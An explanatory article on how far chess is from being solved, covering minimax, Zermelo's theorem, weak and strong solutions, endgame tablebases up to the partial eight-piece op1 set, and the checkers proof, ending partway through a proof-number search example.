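# Weakly Solving Chess: How Far the Game Is from Being Solved, and Chess as an Example of an Achievable Goal

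## What it means to solve a game

Chess is unsolved because nobody has proved whether perfect play by both sides from the starting position leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

A position's game-theoretic value is its result under perfect play. Weakly solving a game means proving the value of its starting position and finding a strategy for each side that secures that value against any opposition. Researchers have done this for several smaller games, including Connect Four and checkers. Once chess was weakly solved, there would be nothing further to do, so solving chess is also an example of a goal that an artificial agent could complete.

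### Perfect information and the game tree

Chess is a two-player game of perfect information, meaning that each player knows the full state of the game and every earlier move, and that chance plays no part once the players have settled who takes White. Backgammon does not qualify because it uses dice, nor does Kriegspiel, a form of chess, because the players cannot see each other's pieces. Chess is also zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss.

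For this purpose, a position includes the arrangement of pieces on the board and four other facts, which Claude Shannon listed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950): which side has the move, whether the kings and rooks have moved (for castling), what the last move was (for en passant captures), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. The count matters because the fifty-move rule makes a game a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The same arrangement of pieces can therefore have different values depending on these other facts.

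The game tree of chess has the starting position at its root and a branch for every legal move from each position. Every path from the root to a finished game is one possible game. A single move by one player is called a ply. The tree is enormous but finite, because the fifty-move rule eventually ends every game. Shannon gave 6,350 moves as the length of the longest possible game.

The rules of chess determine the value of a finished game, which is +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a Black win. The values of all other positions follow by working backwards. A position has the highest value among the positions that can be reached in one move if it is White's turn, and the lowest if it is Black's. This procedure is called minimax, and repeating it ply by ply gives the value of every position from the ends of the game tree back to the root.

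Shannon illustrated minimax with a tree of three White moves and three Black replies to each. He scored the nine resulting positions with rough estimates instead of true results. Black's best replies leave White with +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third. White therefore chooses the first move, and the original position is worth +1. Higher scores elsewhere in the tree don't affect this value, because Black would never allow them.

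The same rule has a compact form if one always measures value from the side of the player to move, as Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, does. Write V(p) for the value of position p, and p·m for the position that move m produces. If the game is over at p, the rules give V(p). Otherwise

V(p) = the maximum, over all legal moves m, of −V(p·m).

The minus sign is there because the opponent has the move in the new position, and whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved.

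### Zermelo's theorem

It follows that exactly one of three things is true of chess: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. This is usually called Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913.

Textbooks often misdescribe Zermelo's argument. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, went back to the original and found that he did not work backwards from finished games. He used no stopping rule, so play could go on forever, and he counted endless play as a draw. He defined a position as winning for White if the set of lines of play by which White wins whatever Black does is not empty. If that set is empty, White may still be able to put off defeat indefinitely, which gives a draw. If White cannot do that either, Black can force a win.

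The three-way division follows from this argument, but Zermelo cared more about how long a win can take. He claimed that a win never takes more moves than there are positions in the game, because if a position came up twice, White could have played his second move from that position the first time and won sooner. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes Kőnig objected that Black might answer differently the second time. László Kalmár fixed this gap in the argument about a year later, and his summary clearly states the three-way result now named after Zermelo. Larson, in *Zermelo 1913*, also holds that statements of this sort follow from the claims in the 1913 paper.

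Schwalbe and Walker reject the claim, found in some accounts, that Zermelo also proved the first player cannot lose. They point out that his argument explicitly allows for a forced win by Black.

So the theorem guarantees that chess has a value but doesn't identify it. Shannon described the result as having "the nature of an existence theorem" and added that no practical method was known for sorting a general position into its class. Two players with such a method would not need to play, because they could tell from the board whether one of them should resign or they should agree to a draw. Shannon thought a draw more likely, citing the world championship match between Capablanca and Alekhine, in which 25 of 34 games were drawn. But even these very strong players made mistakes, and their results are consistent with a forced win too deep for either of them to find.

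### Ultra-weak, weak and strong solutions

People have long used the word "solved" loosely. When Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a human master in a single game, some observers concluded that checkers had been solved, although the program was far from playing perfectly. In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) recalled this episode and set out three definitions of "solved" that most later work has used.

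A game is ultra-weakly solved when someone has determined the value of its starting position. The proof need not show how to play.

A game is weakly solved when, in addition, each player has a strategy that obtains at least this value from the starting position, using reasonable resources. In a drawn game, this means that White and Black each have a strategy that never loses.

A game is strongly solved when there is a strategy that, with reasonable resources, obtains the value of every legal position for both players, including positions that only bad play could have produced. Tic-tac-toe is strongly solved, and so are many chess endgames with few pieces.

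The definition needs the phrase "reasonable resources" because minimax is a finite procedure that a short program can carry out on any finite game. Allis pointed out that without some limit on resources, chess could already be called weakly solved, since a search through its full game tree would produce a perfect strategy. The same would be true of every other finite game, so the term "weakly solved" would no longer distinguish between them. His limit is deliberately approximate, allowing a state-of-the-art computer several minutes per move.

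This limit applies to playing the strategy, not to discovering it. A research group may use years of computer time to find a solution, provided the result can then produce its moves quickly. Under this definition, a procedure too slow on one generation of machines might count as a solution on a later one, and Allis accepted that the exact limit was open to discussion.

The definition allows a strategy to take any form: a huge table, a search program backed by a smaller table, or a formula. Nim can be solved with a formula. Players take turns removing matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can evaluate a position by writing the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches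 give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player to move is in a losing position. This calculation is a strong solution of Nim. No comparable formula for chess is known, and Shannon doubted that one exists because the rules are so arbitrary and complicated.

Each level includes the one below it. A strong solution covers every position, including the starting one, so it contains a weak solution. A weak solution also gives an ultra-weak one, because if the solver plays both sides of a single game, the result is the value of the game. Allis called a game solved only if it was at least weakly solved. According to Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, people who announce that a game is solved usually mean this too, though her definition of a weak solution requires a strategy for only one of the players. Allis requires one for both, which takes considerably more work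 if the game is a draw.

### Proving a value without finding a strategy

It is possible to know the result of a game without knowing how to play it, as in Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides. An extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player, with one extra stone on the board. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible. Since the game cannot end in a draw, the first player must have a winning strategy, but we cannot work out from this argument what it is.

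Shannon found a similar argument that White can get at least a draw in a slightly altered form of chess, where a player may pass instead of moving. If White has a winning move in the starting position, he plays it. If not, he passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position White faced. White had no winning move there, so Black has none either.

Minimax gives the same result. Let v be the value of the starting position for the player to move. If White passes, Black is to move in an equivalent position, which is worth v to Black and so −v to White. Since White can choose his best option and passing is one of them, v ≥ −v, which rules out v = −1, a loss.

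This argument is ultra-weak in kind because it establishes something about the game's value without identifying a move to play. It is not a full ultra-weak solution, even of chess with passing, because it leaves open whether White wins or draws. Hex has no draws, so the same style of argument proves that the first player wins.

The argument fails for real chess because players cannot pass. Even if White has no winning move, White must still move, and Black then faces a different position from the one White faced. The proof therefore does not rule out that every first move by White loses.

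A position in which having to move harms the player is called a zugzwang, and such positions are common in endgames. For example, White may have a king on e6 and a pawn on f7 against a Black king on f8. If Black is to move, his only legal move is king to g7; White replies with king to e7, and the pawn becomes a queen. If White is to move, he can only draw, because moving his king to f6 leaves Black in stalemate and any other king move loses the pawn. White would win if he could pass. *6 man Chess and Zugzwangs*, a study of endgame tables, makes the same comparison and treats losing the move as playing a "null move". Hardly anyone suspects that the starting position of chess is a zugzwang for White, but this has not been ruled out by proof, and Shannon's theorem does not rule it out.

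### Why a weak solution is much smaller than a strong one

A strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent might make, but it needs only one move for each of the player's turns, which saves an enormous amount of work.

In a game where every position offers 3 legal moves and play ends after 4 plies, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 final positions. Anna moves on plies 1 and 3, and Ben on plies 2 and 4. To prove that she can get at least a draw, Anna needs to name only one move at each of her turns, but she has to consider all three at each of Ben's. This leaves 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 final positions, and the proof is complete if none of them is a loss for her. The results in the other 72 don't matter, because they come after moves that Anna does not intend to play. The part of the tree that she needs is called a proof tree.

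Her proof shows that she can get at least a draw. Proving that the value is exactly a draw also requires a proof tree for Ben, to show that she cannot do better. Ben's tree contains one reply at each of his turns and all of Anna's possible moves at hers, so it has 3 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 9 final positions. The two trees share the final position reached when Anna and Ben both follow their strategies. Proving the exact value therefore takes 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 of the 81 final positions.

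| Positions after | Anna's proof tree | Ben's proof tree | Both together | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ply 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ply 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| ply 3 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 27 |
| ply 4 | 9 | 9 | 17 | 81 |

With the starting position included, the two proofs pass through 37 positions. A strong solution would have to cover all 121.

For a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the number of final positions needed for the exact value is

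b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where ⌈d/2⌉ is half of d rounded up and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d rounded down. The whole tree has b^d final positions. When d is even, a proof of one bound needs b^(d/2), the square root of that number, and an exact value needs just under twice as many. The saving grows quickly with depth. With 10 moves per position and 10 plies, the full tree has ten billion final positions, and 199,999 of them suffice.

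Proving that a game is a draw takes two proof trees, one showing that White can avoid losing and the other showing that Black can. Each tree alone leaves open that its own player might win. A win needs only one proof because there is no better result to rule out. In the small example, 9 final positions would be enough to prove that Anna wins. If chess is a draw, as most people expect, a weak solution will have to include both proofs.

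These figures are the best case, in which whoever builds the proof already knows which move to name at each turn. A program has to find that move, and whenever it tries a bad move first, it searches a branch that the finished proof will not contain. The standard method is alpha-beta search, a version of minimax that abandons a branch as soon as it can no longer affect the result. Allis cites a 1975 proof by Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore that alpha-beta search is optimally efficient on uniform trees when the moves are perfectly ordered, best first. With poor ordering, it may have to visit most of the tree. Good guesses about which moves are best therefore help a solver a great deal, even though they are not part of the proof's logic.

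The count for real games also differs from the model's, because the number of legal moves varies between positions and different move orders often lead to the same position, which a program with enough memory needs to examine only once. The formula helps explain why weak solutions can be feasible when strong ones are not, but it does not by itself provide an estimate for chess.

### What a weak solver may not know

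A program that has weakly solved a game can still pass up a win. Allis used the example of tic-tac-toe. The game is a draw with perfect play, so a weak solver only has to draw, even if its opponent blunders and allows a win.

A weak solution guarantees only the value of the starting position, even if the opponent later makes a mistake. Suppose that chess is a draw and a weak solver plays White. Its strategy includes a reply to every Black move, even one that gives away the queen for nothing, but that reply only has to keep the draw. The search that produced the strategy could stop once it found one such reply, perhaps one leading to a repetition of moves, without checking whether another move would win.

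If instead the game is a win for White, the solver may be useless as Black. Every legal move secures "at least" a loss, so any play by the losing side meets the definition. Allis accepted this because a weak solver that plays each colour equally often will never lose a match, which he considered enough to call a game solved.

Other positions are missing from the solution. If White's strategy begins with the king's pawn, it must answer every Black reply, but it need not include any position that arises only after White opens with the queen's pawn. The solver may therefore have no proven answer for a half-finished game. To fill part of this gap, Takizawa proposed the semi-strong solution, which covers every position that can arise while at least one side has played perfectly. It would punish the lost queen correctly, but a game in which both players had already made mistakes could still fall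 outside it.

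## Chess endgames: a strong solution for positions with few pieces

Programmers have strongly solved almost every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns. They worked backwards from finished games, a method called retrograde analysis, and stored the results in tables called tablebases.

### Working backwards from checkmate

The ending of king and queen against king is small enough to follow from start to finish. Suppose that White has the queen.

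A program begins by listing the positions. Three pieces can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, but without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the play, so the program needs only one copy of each arrangement. Kryukov counts 462 distinct placements of the two kings in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames*. The queen can go on any of the other 62 squares, which gives 462 × 62 = 28,644 placements. The program considers each placement with White to move and with Black to move, and discards the illegal cases in which Black is in check on White's turn.

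Next it marks the checkmates, which are positions where Black is to move, White attacks the Black king, and Black has no legal move. In one example, the Black king is on b8, the White queen is on b7 and the White king is on c6.

The program then steps back one ply, to positions with White to move. If any White move leads to a marked checkmate, White wins in one ply. For example, if the queen in the position above stands on h7 instead, White can move it to b7 with checkmate.

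One ply further back, it is Black's turn, and Black is lost only if every legal move leads to a position the program has already marked as a White win. With the Black king on c8, the White king on c6 and the queen on h7, Black can move only to b8 or d8, and the queen then mates on b7 or d7 respectively. Black therefore loses in two plies. If the White king is on c5 instead and it is White's turn, White has no immediate mate but can move the king to c6, which reaches the position just described and wins in three plies.

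The program repeats these two steps until a pass marks nothing new. The longest wins in this ending take ten moves. Every position still unmarked is a draw, because the program would have marked it by then if White could force mate. In some of these draws Black can capture the queen, and in others Black is stalemated, as with the Black king on a8 and the queen on b6. A program has to treat stalemates separately, because Black has no legal moves and so it is trivially true that every legal move loses.

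If both sides have enough material to win, the program also marks the positions where White is checkmated. It also needs the results of any ending that a capture or promotion can produce. For instance, king and queen against king and rook depends on the three-piece endings that remain after either side captures. Programmers therefore solve the endings with the fewest pieces first.

Examining all of Black's moves again on every pass would be slow for large endings. *On Solving the Problem of 7-Piece Chess Endgames* (Zakharov, Malkovskii and Mostyaev, 2019) describes a faster version. The program first stores the number of legal moves in each position. It then makes moves backwards from each solved position and updates the positions that could have come before, subtracting one from their counts of unexamined moves. When a count reaches zero, all the moves from that position have known results,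 so its value is settled. The method suits supercomputers whose processors don't share memory, because no processor has to wait for another to look up a value. However, the program is much more complicated and has to generate legal moves in reverse.

### What a tablebase stores

A tablebase has a separate table for each combination of pieces, with an entry for every position. The entry gives the result and usually the number of moves to a goal such as checkmate. To choose a move, a program looks up the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best outcome. A player who knew only the results could move back and forth between won positions without making progress.

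Tablebases use several measures of distance. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement by the free online chess server, defines three:

- Depth to mate (DTM) counts the moves until checkmate.
- Depth to conversion (DTC) stops counting sooner if the winning side captures something or promotes a pawn and still has a won position.
- Depth to zeroing (DTZ) also stops at ordinary pawn moves, as long as they keep the win. Captures and pawn moves reset the count for the fifty-move rule to zero.

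The measures can lead to different choices of move. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on c2, and Black has a king on b8 and a rook on d1. White can play the queen to c7 with check and give mate on the next move, so the depth to mate is two. White can also capture the rook at once, so the depth to conversion is one. A program using DTC takes the rook, and mate then comes on the third move instead of the second. Both measures eventually lead to mate, because only a limited number of captures and promotions are possible.

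Most tablebases leave out positions in which a player may still castle, which make up about 0.16 percent of seven-piece positions by Kryukov's counts. The tables are therefore a strong solution for all other positions, though some ignore the fifty-move rule.

### From three pieces to seven

According to Zakharov and colleagues, Ken Thompson, the creator of Unix, computed the four-piece tables, then the five-piece tables and some six-piece ones, between 1970 and 2000. Haworth (2005) reported that Eugene Nalimov, a programmer at Microsoft, had completed a six-piece set; completing the seven-piece tables took another seven years.

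Victor Zakharov and Vladimir Makhnychev computed the seven-piece endings on the Lomonosov supercomputer at Moscow State University. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Lomonosov Tablebases*, they finished the endings with four pieces against three in July 2012 and those with five against two in August. Chessdom, a chess news site, reported that the work took six months and produced 525 four-against-three tables and 350 five-against-two tables, totaling 140 TB. Zakharov and Makhnychev left out the 126 combinations of six pieces against a lone king, which would bring the total to 1,001, because the results are rather obvious.

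In 2018 Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed a much smaller set, called Syzygy, that includes those 126 endings. Guo ran the computation for five months, mainly on two machines, one with 384 threads and more than 1 TB of memory. The result takes up 18.4 TB, or about 0.35 bits per position, by revoof's calculation in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Syzygy stores DTZ, while the Lomonosov tables store the distance to mate. Zakharov and colleagues later compressed their own tables to 96 TB by replacing values that a program can easily recompute with whatever values compress best.

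The following table combines Kryukov's counts with the approximate sizes of the tables. The growth column divides each count by the one above it.

| Pieces | Distinct legal positions | Growth | Tables with distance to mate | Syzygy tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | | | |
| 4 | 125,246,598 | 340 | | |
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 207 | 7 GB | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 146 | 1.2 TB | 160 GB |
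| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 112 | 140 TB | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,176,306,877,748,245 | 90 | incomplete | incomplete |

Part of the growth comes from the 57 free squares on which an eighth piece can stand. The extra piece also allows more combinations of material. *Number of Chess endgames* lists 1,001 for seven pieces and 2,520 for eight, an increase by a factor of 2.5. The average eight-piece ending is only about 36 times as large as the average seven-piece ending, rather than 57 times, because many of the new combinations contain identical pieces, and exchanging two identical knights does not produce a new position. The total growth is therefore about a factor of 90 (36 × 2.5).

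### Eight pieces

As of October 2026, nobody has announced a complete eight-piece tablebase, but a large part of the work is done, most of it by Marc Bourzutschky, an American physicist who had already worked on the seven-piece endings.

Rocky64's *Eight-piece tablebases* quotes Bourzutschky's first report, from 2021, when he had generated about 15 percent of the endings without pawns. By May 2022 he had two large collections, one of pawnless endings and the other of endings in which a White pawn and a Black pawn block each other. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* (2022) reports a combined size of 70 TB for the two collections and an expected size of more than 700 TB for the complete set. Work on the rest was then paused, and Bourzutschky was looking for someone with the resources to help.

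It is less clear whether Bourzutschky has finished the pawnless endings, though ChessBase wrote as if he had. In *Tablebase suggestion*, a computer chess forum thread (Nordlandia and syzygy, 2026), de Man, who posts as "syzygy", went through Bourzutschky's published statistics. As far as de Man could tell, every table in them has at least two identical pieces of the same colour. The largest pawnless endings have no such pair, so they are probably still missing.

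De Man also explained why these are difficult. With six different pieces besides the two kings, there are

462 × 62 × 61 × 60 × 59 × 58 × 57 ≈ 2.04 × 10¹³

placements. At one byte for each placement and each side to move, the program needs about 41 trillion bytes of working memory, or 37.2 TB in the binary units that de Man used. Another algorithm needs only one bit per placement for one side at a time, which brings the requirement down to 2.32 TB. Two identical pieces halve it again, to 1.16 TB, and Bourzutschky's workstations had 1.5 TB. De Man expected the finished set to occupy one or two petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 TB) and thought that somebody would eventually generate it. He was less sure about nine pieces.

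Endings with pawns are also difficult because a pawn can promote to a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and a program must first solve every eight-piece ending that a promotion could produce. For king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, Lichess counts 175 of these endings. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce the number to 8, but some positions would then get the wrong value, because a player occasionally has to promote to a lesser piece to win or to avoid losing.

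The newest release avoids most of this work. In February 2026 Lichess announced that it had put online a partial eight-piece tablebase called op1. Bourzutschky computed it, and Niklas Fiekas helped publish it. The files take up 63 TiB (about 69 TB) and were shipped across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

Op1 covers eight-piece positions with at least one opposing pair, meaning a White pawn and a Black pawn that block each other's path on the same file. A White pawn on a2 and a Black pawn on a7 form such a pair, even though the squares between them are empty. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, and a capture leaves seven pieces, which the existing tables already cover. Any other move, including the promotion of another pawn, leaves the opposing pair in place, so the new position also belongs to op1. Bourzutschky could therefore solve op1 without first solving the other eight-piece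 endings.

The restriction also shrinks the tables. A white pawn and a black pawn can stand on the board in 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways, but only 120 of these are opposing pairs, 15 on each of the eight files. Op1 has about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions, which is 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions and only slightly more than the number with seven pieces. Yet Lichess found that about half of the eight-piece endings in games belong to it, probably because a game begins with eight opposing pairs and at least one often survives.

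op1 covers a position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish that a bishop move to the corner was Black's only way to draw, and op1 confirms this.

The op1 tables omit all eight-piece positions without an opposing pair, and those in which one side has only a king and a pawn. According to Lichess, full eight-piece tables "are not on the horizon". Bourzutschky and Fiekas have started on nine-piece positions with two opposing pairs, arranged so that every capture leads into op1, but have so far done only the cases with no other pawns. These tables need little memory. Ajedrecista (2026), in *Tablebase suggestion*, quotes a post in which de Man put the requirement at 82.5 GB for eight pieces with one pair and about 1.2 GB for nine with two, and asked why nobody should go on to ten pieces with three pairs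 and eleven with four. The pattern can continue only to five pairs, because a position with p pairs has 7 + p pieces, which must include 2p paired pawns and two kings. With five pairs, all twelve pieces are kings and pawns.

### The longest wins and the fifty-move rule

The longest forced checkmate in the seven-piece tables takes 549 moves. White has a king, queen and pawn against Black's king, rook, bishop and knight. Zakharov and colleagues report that Garry Kasparov looked at the solution and found the first 400 moves seemingly random, but many of White's moves are the only ones that keep the win.

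Much of this record's length comes from an ending with different material. After only six moves White promotes the pawn to a knight, which leads to a long struggle of queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight. Bourzutschky therefore prefers to measure records by depth to conversion, because initial captures or promotions don't add to it. By that measure the seven-piece record is 517 moves, which he and Yakov Konoval found in 2006. This matches the Syzygy tables, where revoof gives 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves, before White makes a winning capture in the longest ending.

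With eight pieces, the longest known win takes 584 moves, counted until checkmate or a won seven-piece ending. White has a king, a rook, two bishops and a pawn against a king, queen and pawn, and the pawns block each other on h2 and h3. Both bishops are on dark squares, so one of them must be a promoted pawn. The number comes from Bourzutschky's notes, reproduced in *How is work on 8-man tablebases progressing?* (Halbersma and syzygy, 2024), and two independent programs confirmed it. The position has two pawns, although ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) presented this as a result for pawnless endings. The longest pawnless win Bourzutschky reported in 2021 took 400 moves.

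The 584-move win is 13 percent longer than the 517-move one. The 549-move figure is not comparable because it counts all the way to mate. Many people had expected a far larger increase. The longest mates with five, six and seven pieces take 115, 262 and 549 moves, and from this rough doubling some had derived "Haworth's Law", which predicted a win of about a thousand moves with eight. De Man called the idea baseless. Bourzutschky suggested that a more crowded board offers more captures, which shorten the play, so the lengths may be close to their limit. He acknowledged that nine pieces might behave differently, because the two sides can no longer have equal material by the usual piece values. The eight-piece tables are still incomplete, so 584 moves is only the longest win found so far.

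Under the rules of chess, these record wins are draws. In the 584-move ending, neither pawn can move and White cannot make a winning capture for hundreds of moves, so Black can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. Players call such a position a cursed win. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) used to allow more moves for some of these endings, but it restored the fifty-move limit for all endings in 1992, after tablebases had revealed more and more exceptions.

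The fifty-move rule also makes the value of a position depend on earlier moves. Suppose that White needs 30 moves to force a winning capture or pawn move. If Black has just made a capture, White has enough time. If 25 moves have already passed without a capture or pawn move, White would need 55 in all, and the position is a draw. DTZ tables store the distance to the next capture or pawn move, so a program can use Syzygy to play correctly under the rule. Op1 stores DTC and does not account for the rule, so Lichess marks results that are uncertain because of it.

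The fifty-move rule can turn a win into a draw, but it can't change a draw, because a player who can hold out forever can also hold out for fifty moves. A draw in a table that ignores the rule is therefore also a draw in real chess, but a long win has to be checked against the rule.

### Why adding pieces will not reach the starting position

The starting position has 32 pieces, 24 more than the endings that programmers are now working on. The growth factor in the number of positions has fallen with each added piece, from 340 to 90, and it will continue to fall as the board fills up. But even if each piece after the eighth multiplied the number of positions by only 10, tables for 32 pieces would have to cover about 4 × 10⁴⁰ positions. At Syzygy's 0.35 bits per position, they would take up more than 10²⁷ TB.

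Zakharov and colleagues expect tables for at most 12 or 13 pieces in this century, assuming that each additional piece requires a hundred times more storage. Even this looks optimistic, because at that rate the Syzygy tables would grow from 18.4 TB for seven pieces to about 180 billion TB for twelve. Better compression would help, but no known method would reduce the size nearly enough.

Tables must be built in order of piece count, because a table of nine-piece endings needs the eight-piece results for its captures, and those need the seven-piece results. The number of separate tables also rises, to 5,720 at nine pieces and 393,114 at sixteen. Op1 avoids part of this work because it is restricted to a set of positions that only captures can leave, but most positions don't belong to such a small set.

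Retrograde analysis also uses most of its computation on positions that a weak solution would never need. A weak solution of chess needs an ending with two dark-squared bishops only if an opponent could force the game into it. A program working backwards cannot determine which endings an opponent could force, so it has to solve all of them.

### Using tablebases in a search from the starting position

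A forward search, by contrast, can ignore positions that its chosen strategy avoids, but it has to follow the remaining lines until it can establish their values. Tablebases let it stop as soon as seven pieces are left and look up the exact result, where it might otherwise have to continue to checkmate or a draw. The lookup replaces the rest of the search along that line, including wins hundreds of moves long that no search could find in a reasonable time.

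In the uniform tree described earlier, a proof of one bound needs about b^(d/2) final positions. With 10 moves per position, the proof becomes ten billion times smaller if every line can stop 20 plies sooner. The proof that solved checkers combined a forward search with endgame databases in this way.

Chess engines already do something similar during play. Syzygy stores results (win, draw or loss) and distances in separate files, and an engine constantly consults the results when deciding which endings to aim for. A proof may need even less information, because showing that White can at least draw only requires knowing that a position is not lost for White. Rein Halbersma pointed out in the 2024 forum discussion that the checkers researchers had pioneered databases that store such bounds instead of exact values.

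In chess, however, a search reaches the tables very late. A line that starts with 32 pieces needs 25 captures to reach the seven-piece tables, unless it ends earlier in mate or a draw. Complete eight-piece tables would reduce this to 24. De Man wrote in the same discussion that there was "no chance" that eight-piece tables, partial or complete, would help anyone solve the game. Such tables would make the proof smaller, but nearly all of the search would still involve positions with too many pieces for any table.

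## Checkers: a weak solution after eighteen years of computing

In 2007 a University of Alberta group led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that checkers is a draw. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) presents a strategy for each side that never loses from the starting position, which makes the result a weak solution. The group built endgame databases, as chess programmers do, and searched forward from the starting position until every line they needed reached a known result.

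### The game and the project

Each player starts with twelve pieces, called checkers, and Black moves first. A checker moves one square diagonally forward and captures by jumping over an enemy piece. When it reaches the far side of the board, it becomes a king, which can also move backward. A player who can capture must do so, and a player with no pieces or no legal move loses. Repeating a position leads to a draw.

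Checkers uses only 32 of the board's 64 squares, and the pieces can be arranged on them in 500,995,484,682,338,672,639 ways, or about 5 × 10²⁰. This total includes many positions that cannot arise in a game, such as twelve kings against twelve kings.

Schaeffer set out in 1989 to beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Schaeffer's program, Chinook, narrowly lost a match to Tinsley in 1992. Tinsley fell ill during the rematch in 1994, withdrew after six draws and died some months later, so nobody knew which was the better player. If perfect play in checkers led to a draw, a program that had solved the game could never lose.

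In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) thought a proof might soon be possible. But their first attempt failed in 1997, according to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, and the group put the project on hold until 2001. By then computers had improved so much that the eight-piece databases, which had taken seven years, took only a month to recompute. The group completed the ten-piece databases in 2005, and the University of Alberta announced on the project's news page that checkers was solved on 29 April 2007. In the final year the search ran on an average of 50 computers.

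### The databases

The databases contain the value of each of the 39,271,258,813,439 positions with ten or fewer pieces. That is only about one in 13 million of the positions in the game.

As in chess, the group solved the positions with the fewest pieces first. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes how they divided the positions for each set of pieces into slices, according to how far forward each player's most advanced checker was. Ordinary checkers never move backward, so once one of these leading checkers has advanced a row, the game cannot return to the earlier slice. The program could therefore solve the slices with the furthest advanced checkers first and use the results to solve the others. The largest slice still had 171 billion positions.

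The finished databases take up 237 GB and hold about 154 positions per byte, or roughly 0.05 bits per position. They record only whether a position is a win, a loss or a draw, while the Syzygy chess tables also store distances and use 0.35 bits per position. The group also left out the value of any position in which either side could capture if it had the move, since a program can recompute it from other entries. Such positions typically make up three-quarters of a slice. The remaining values often repeat many times in a row, and the files store each run as a single length.

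The databases save the forward search a great deal of work, since one known ten-piece win takes 279 plies. The search also reaches them fairly soon, because captures are compulsory in checkers and only 14 are needed to get from 24 pieces to 10. A chess game needs 25 captures to reach the seven-piece tables.

### The search from the starting position

In the forward search, a program called the proof-tree manager stored the unfinished proof and chose which positions to investigate next. It sent them, several hundred at a time, to other computers running a solver, which tried to determine the value of each position.

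The group gave the manager a line of play that human experts considered best for both sides. *Solving Checkers*, a 2005 progress report by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, describes how the manager solves the last position in this line, then moves back one ply and solves that position in turn. The proof doesn't depend on the experts being right, but without their line the program spent a lot of time looking for relevant positions.

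The solver first ran Chinook for about 15 seconds. Chinook searched 17 to 23 plies ahead with alpha-beta and estimated how good the position was, occasionally finding a proven win or loss. If Chinook found neither, a second program spent up to 100 seconds trying to prove the position's exact value or a bound on it, such as "at least a draw". If both programs failed to prove anything, the manager could still use Chinook's estimate to help decide what to do next.

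The manager used these estimates to build an outline of the proof before filling in the details. For the first opening, the group began with a threshold of 125 points, where an extra checker was worth 100. The manager provisionally counted any score above 125 as a win and any score below −125 as a loss. Once it had a complete proof on those assumptions, it raised the threshold by 5 points and returned to the positions that no longer qualified. It repeated this until the threshold was higher than any possible estimate, so the finished proof contained no estimates.

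The outline for that opening took one month. Raising the threshold until nothing was provisional, and checking for bugs, took another eight months. Most of the work went into positions that experts would consider hopeless for one side, because the losing player could keep sacrificing pieces to delay reaching the databases. In 2004 the group had roughly estimated the relevant part of the game at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ positions, but that estimate ignored these lopsided positions, which a proof has to deal with.

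### Proof-number search

Both the manager and the second program in the solver used proof-number search, which Schaeffer and colleagues took from Allis's thesis. Proof-number search answers a yes-or-no question about a position, such as whether Black can force a win. It always works next on the part of the tree that seems to need the fewest further results to settle the question.

Each position has a proof number, which is the smallest number of unexamined positions that would have to turn out well for the answer to be yes. Its disproof number is the smallest number that would have to turn out badly for the answer to be no. Both numbers start at 1 for a new position. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) gives the rules for combining them. If it is Black's turn, one winning move is enough, so the position takes the lowest proof number among its moves. If it is White's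 turn, Black must win against every reply, so the program adds the proof numbers. The program adds disproof numbers on Black's turns and takes the lowest on White's.

Suppose Black has two moves, A and B. White has three replies to A and two replies to B, and the program has examined none of them. Proving that A wins would take three results, and proving that B wins would take two, so the program starts with B.

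The program looks at White's first reply to B and finds that Black must capture, after which White has three possible moves. Black would have to win against all three, and also against White's other reply to B. The proof number of B therefore rises from 2 to 4, and A, with 3, now looks easier. The program switches to A and finds that White's first reply leads to a draw in the database, so A cannot be a winning move, whatever the other two replies lead to. The program returns to B, tries White's second reply and finds another database draw.

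| After the program examines | A: proof, disproof | B: proof, disproof | Black's position: proof, disproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B, first reply and forced capture | 3, 1 | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |
| A, first reply | ∞, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
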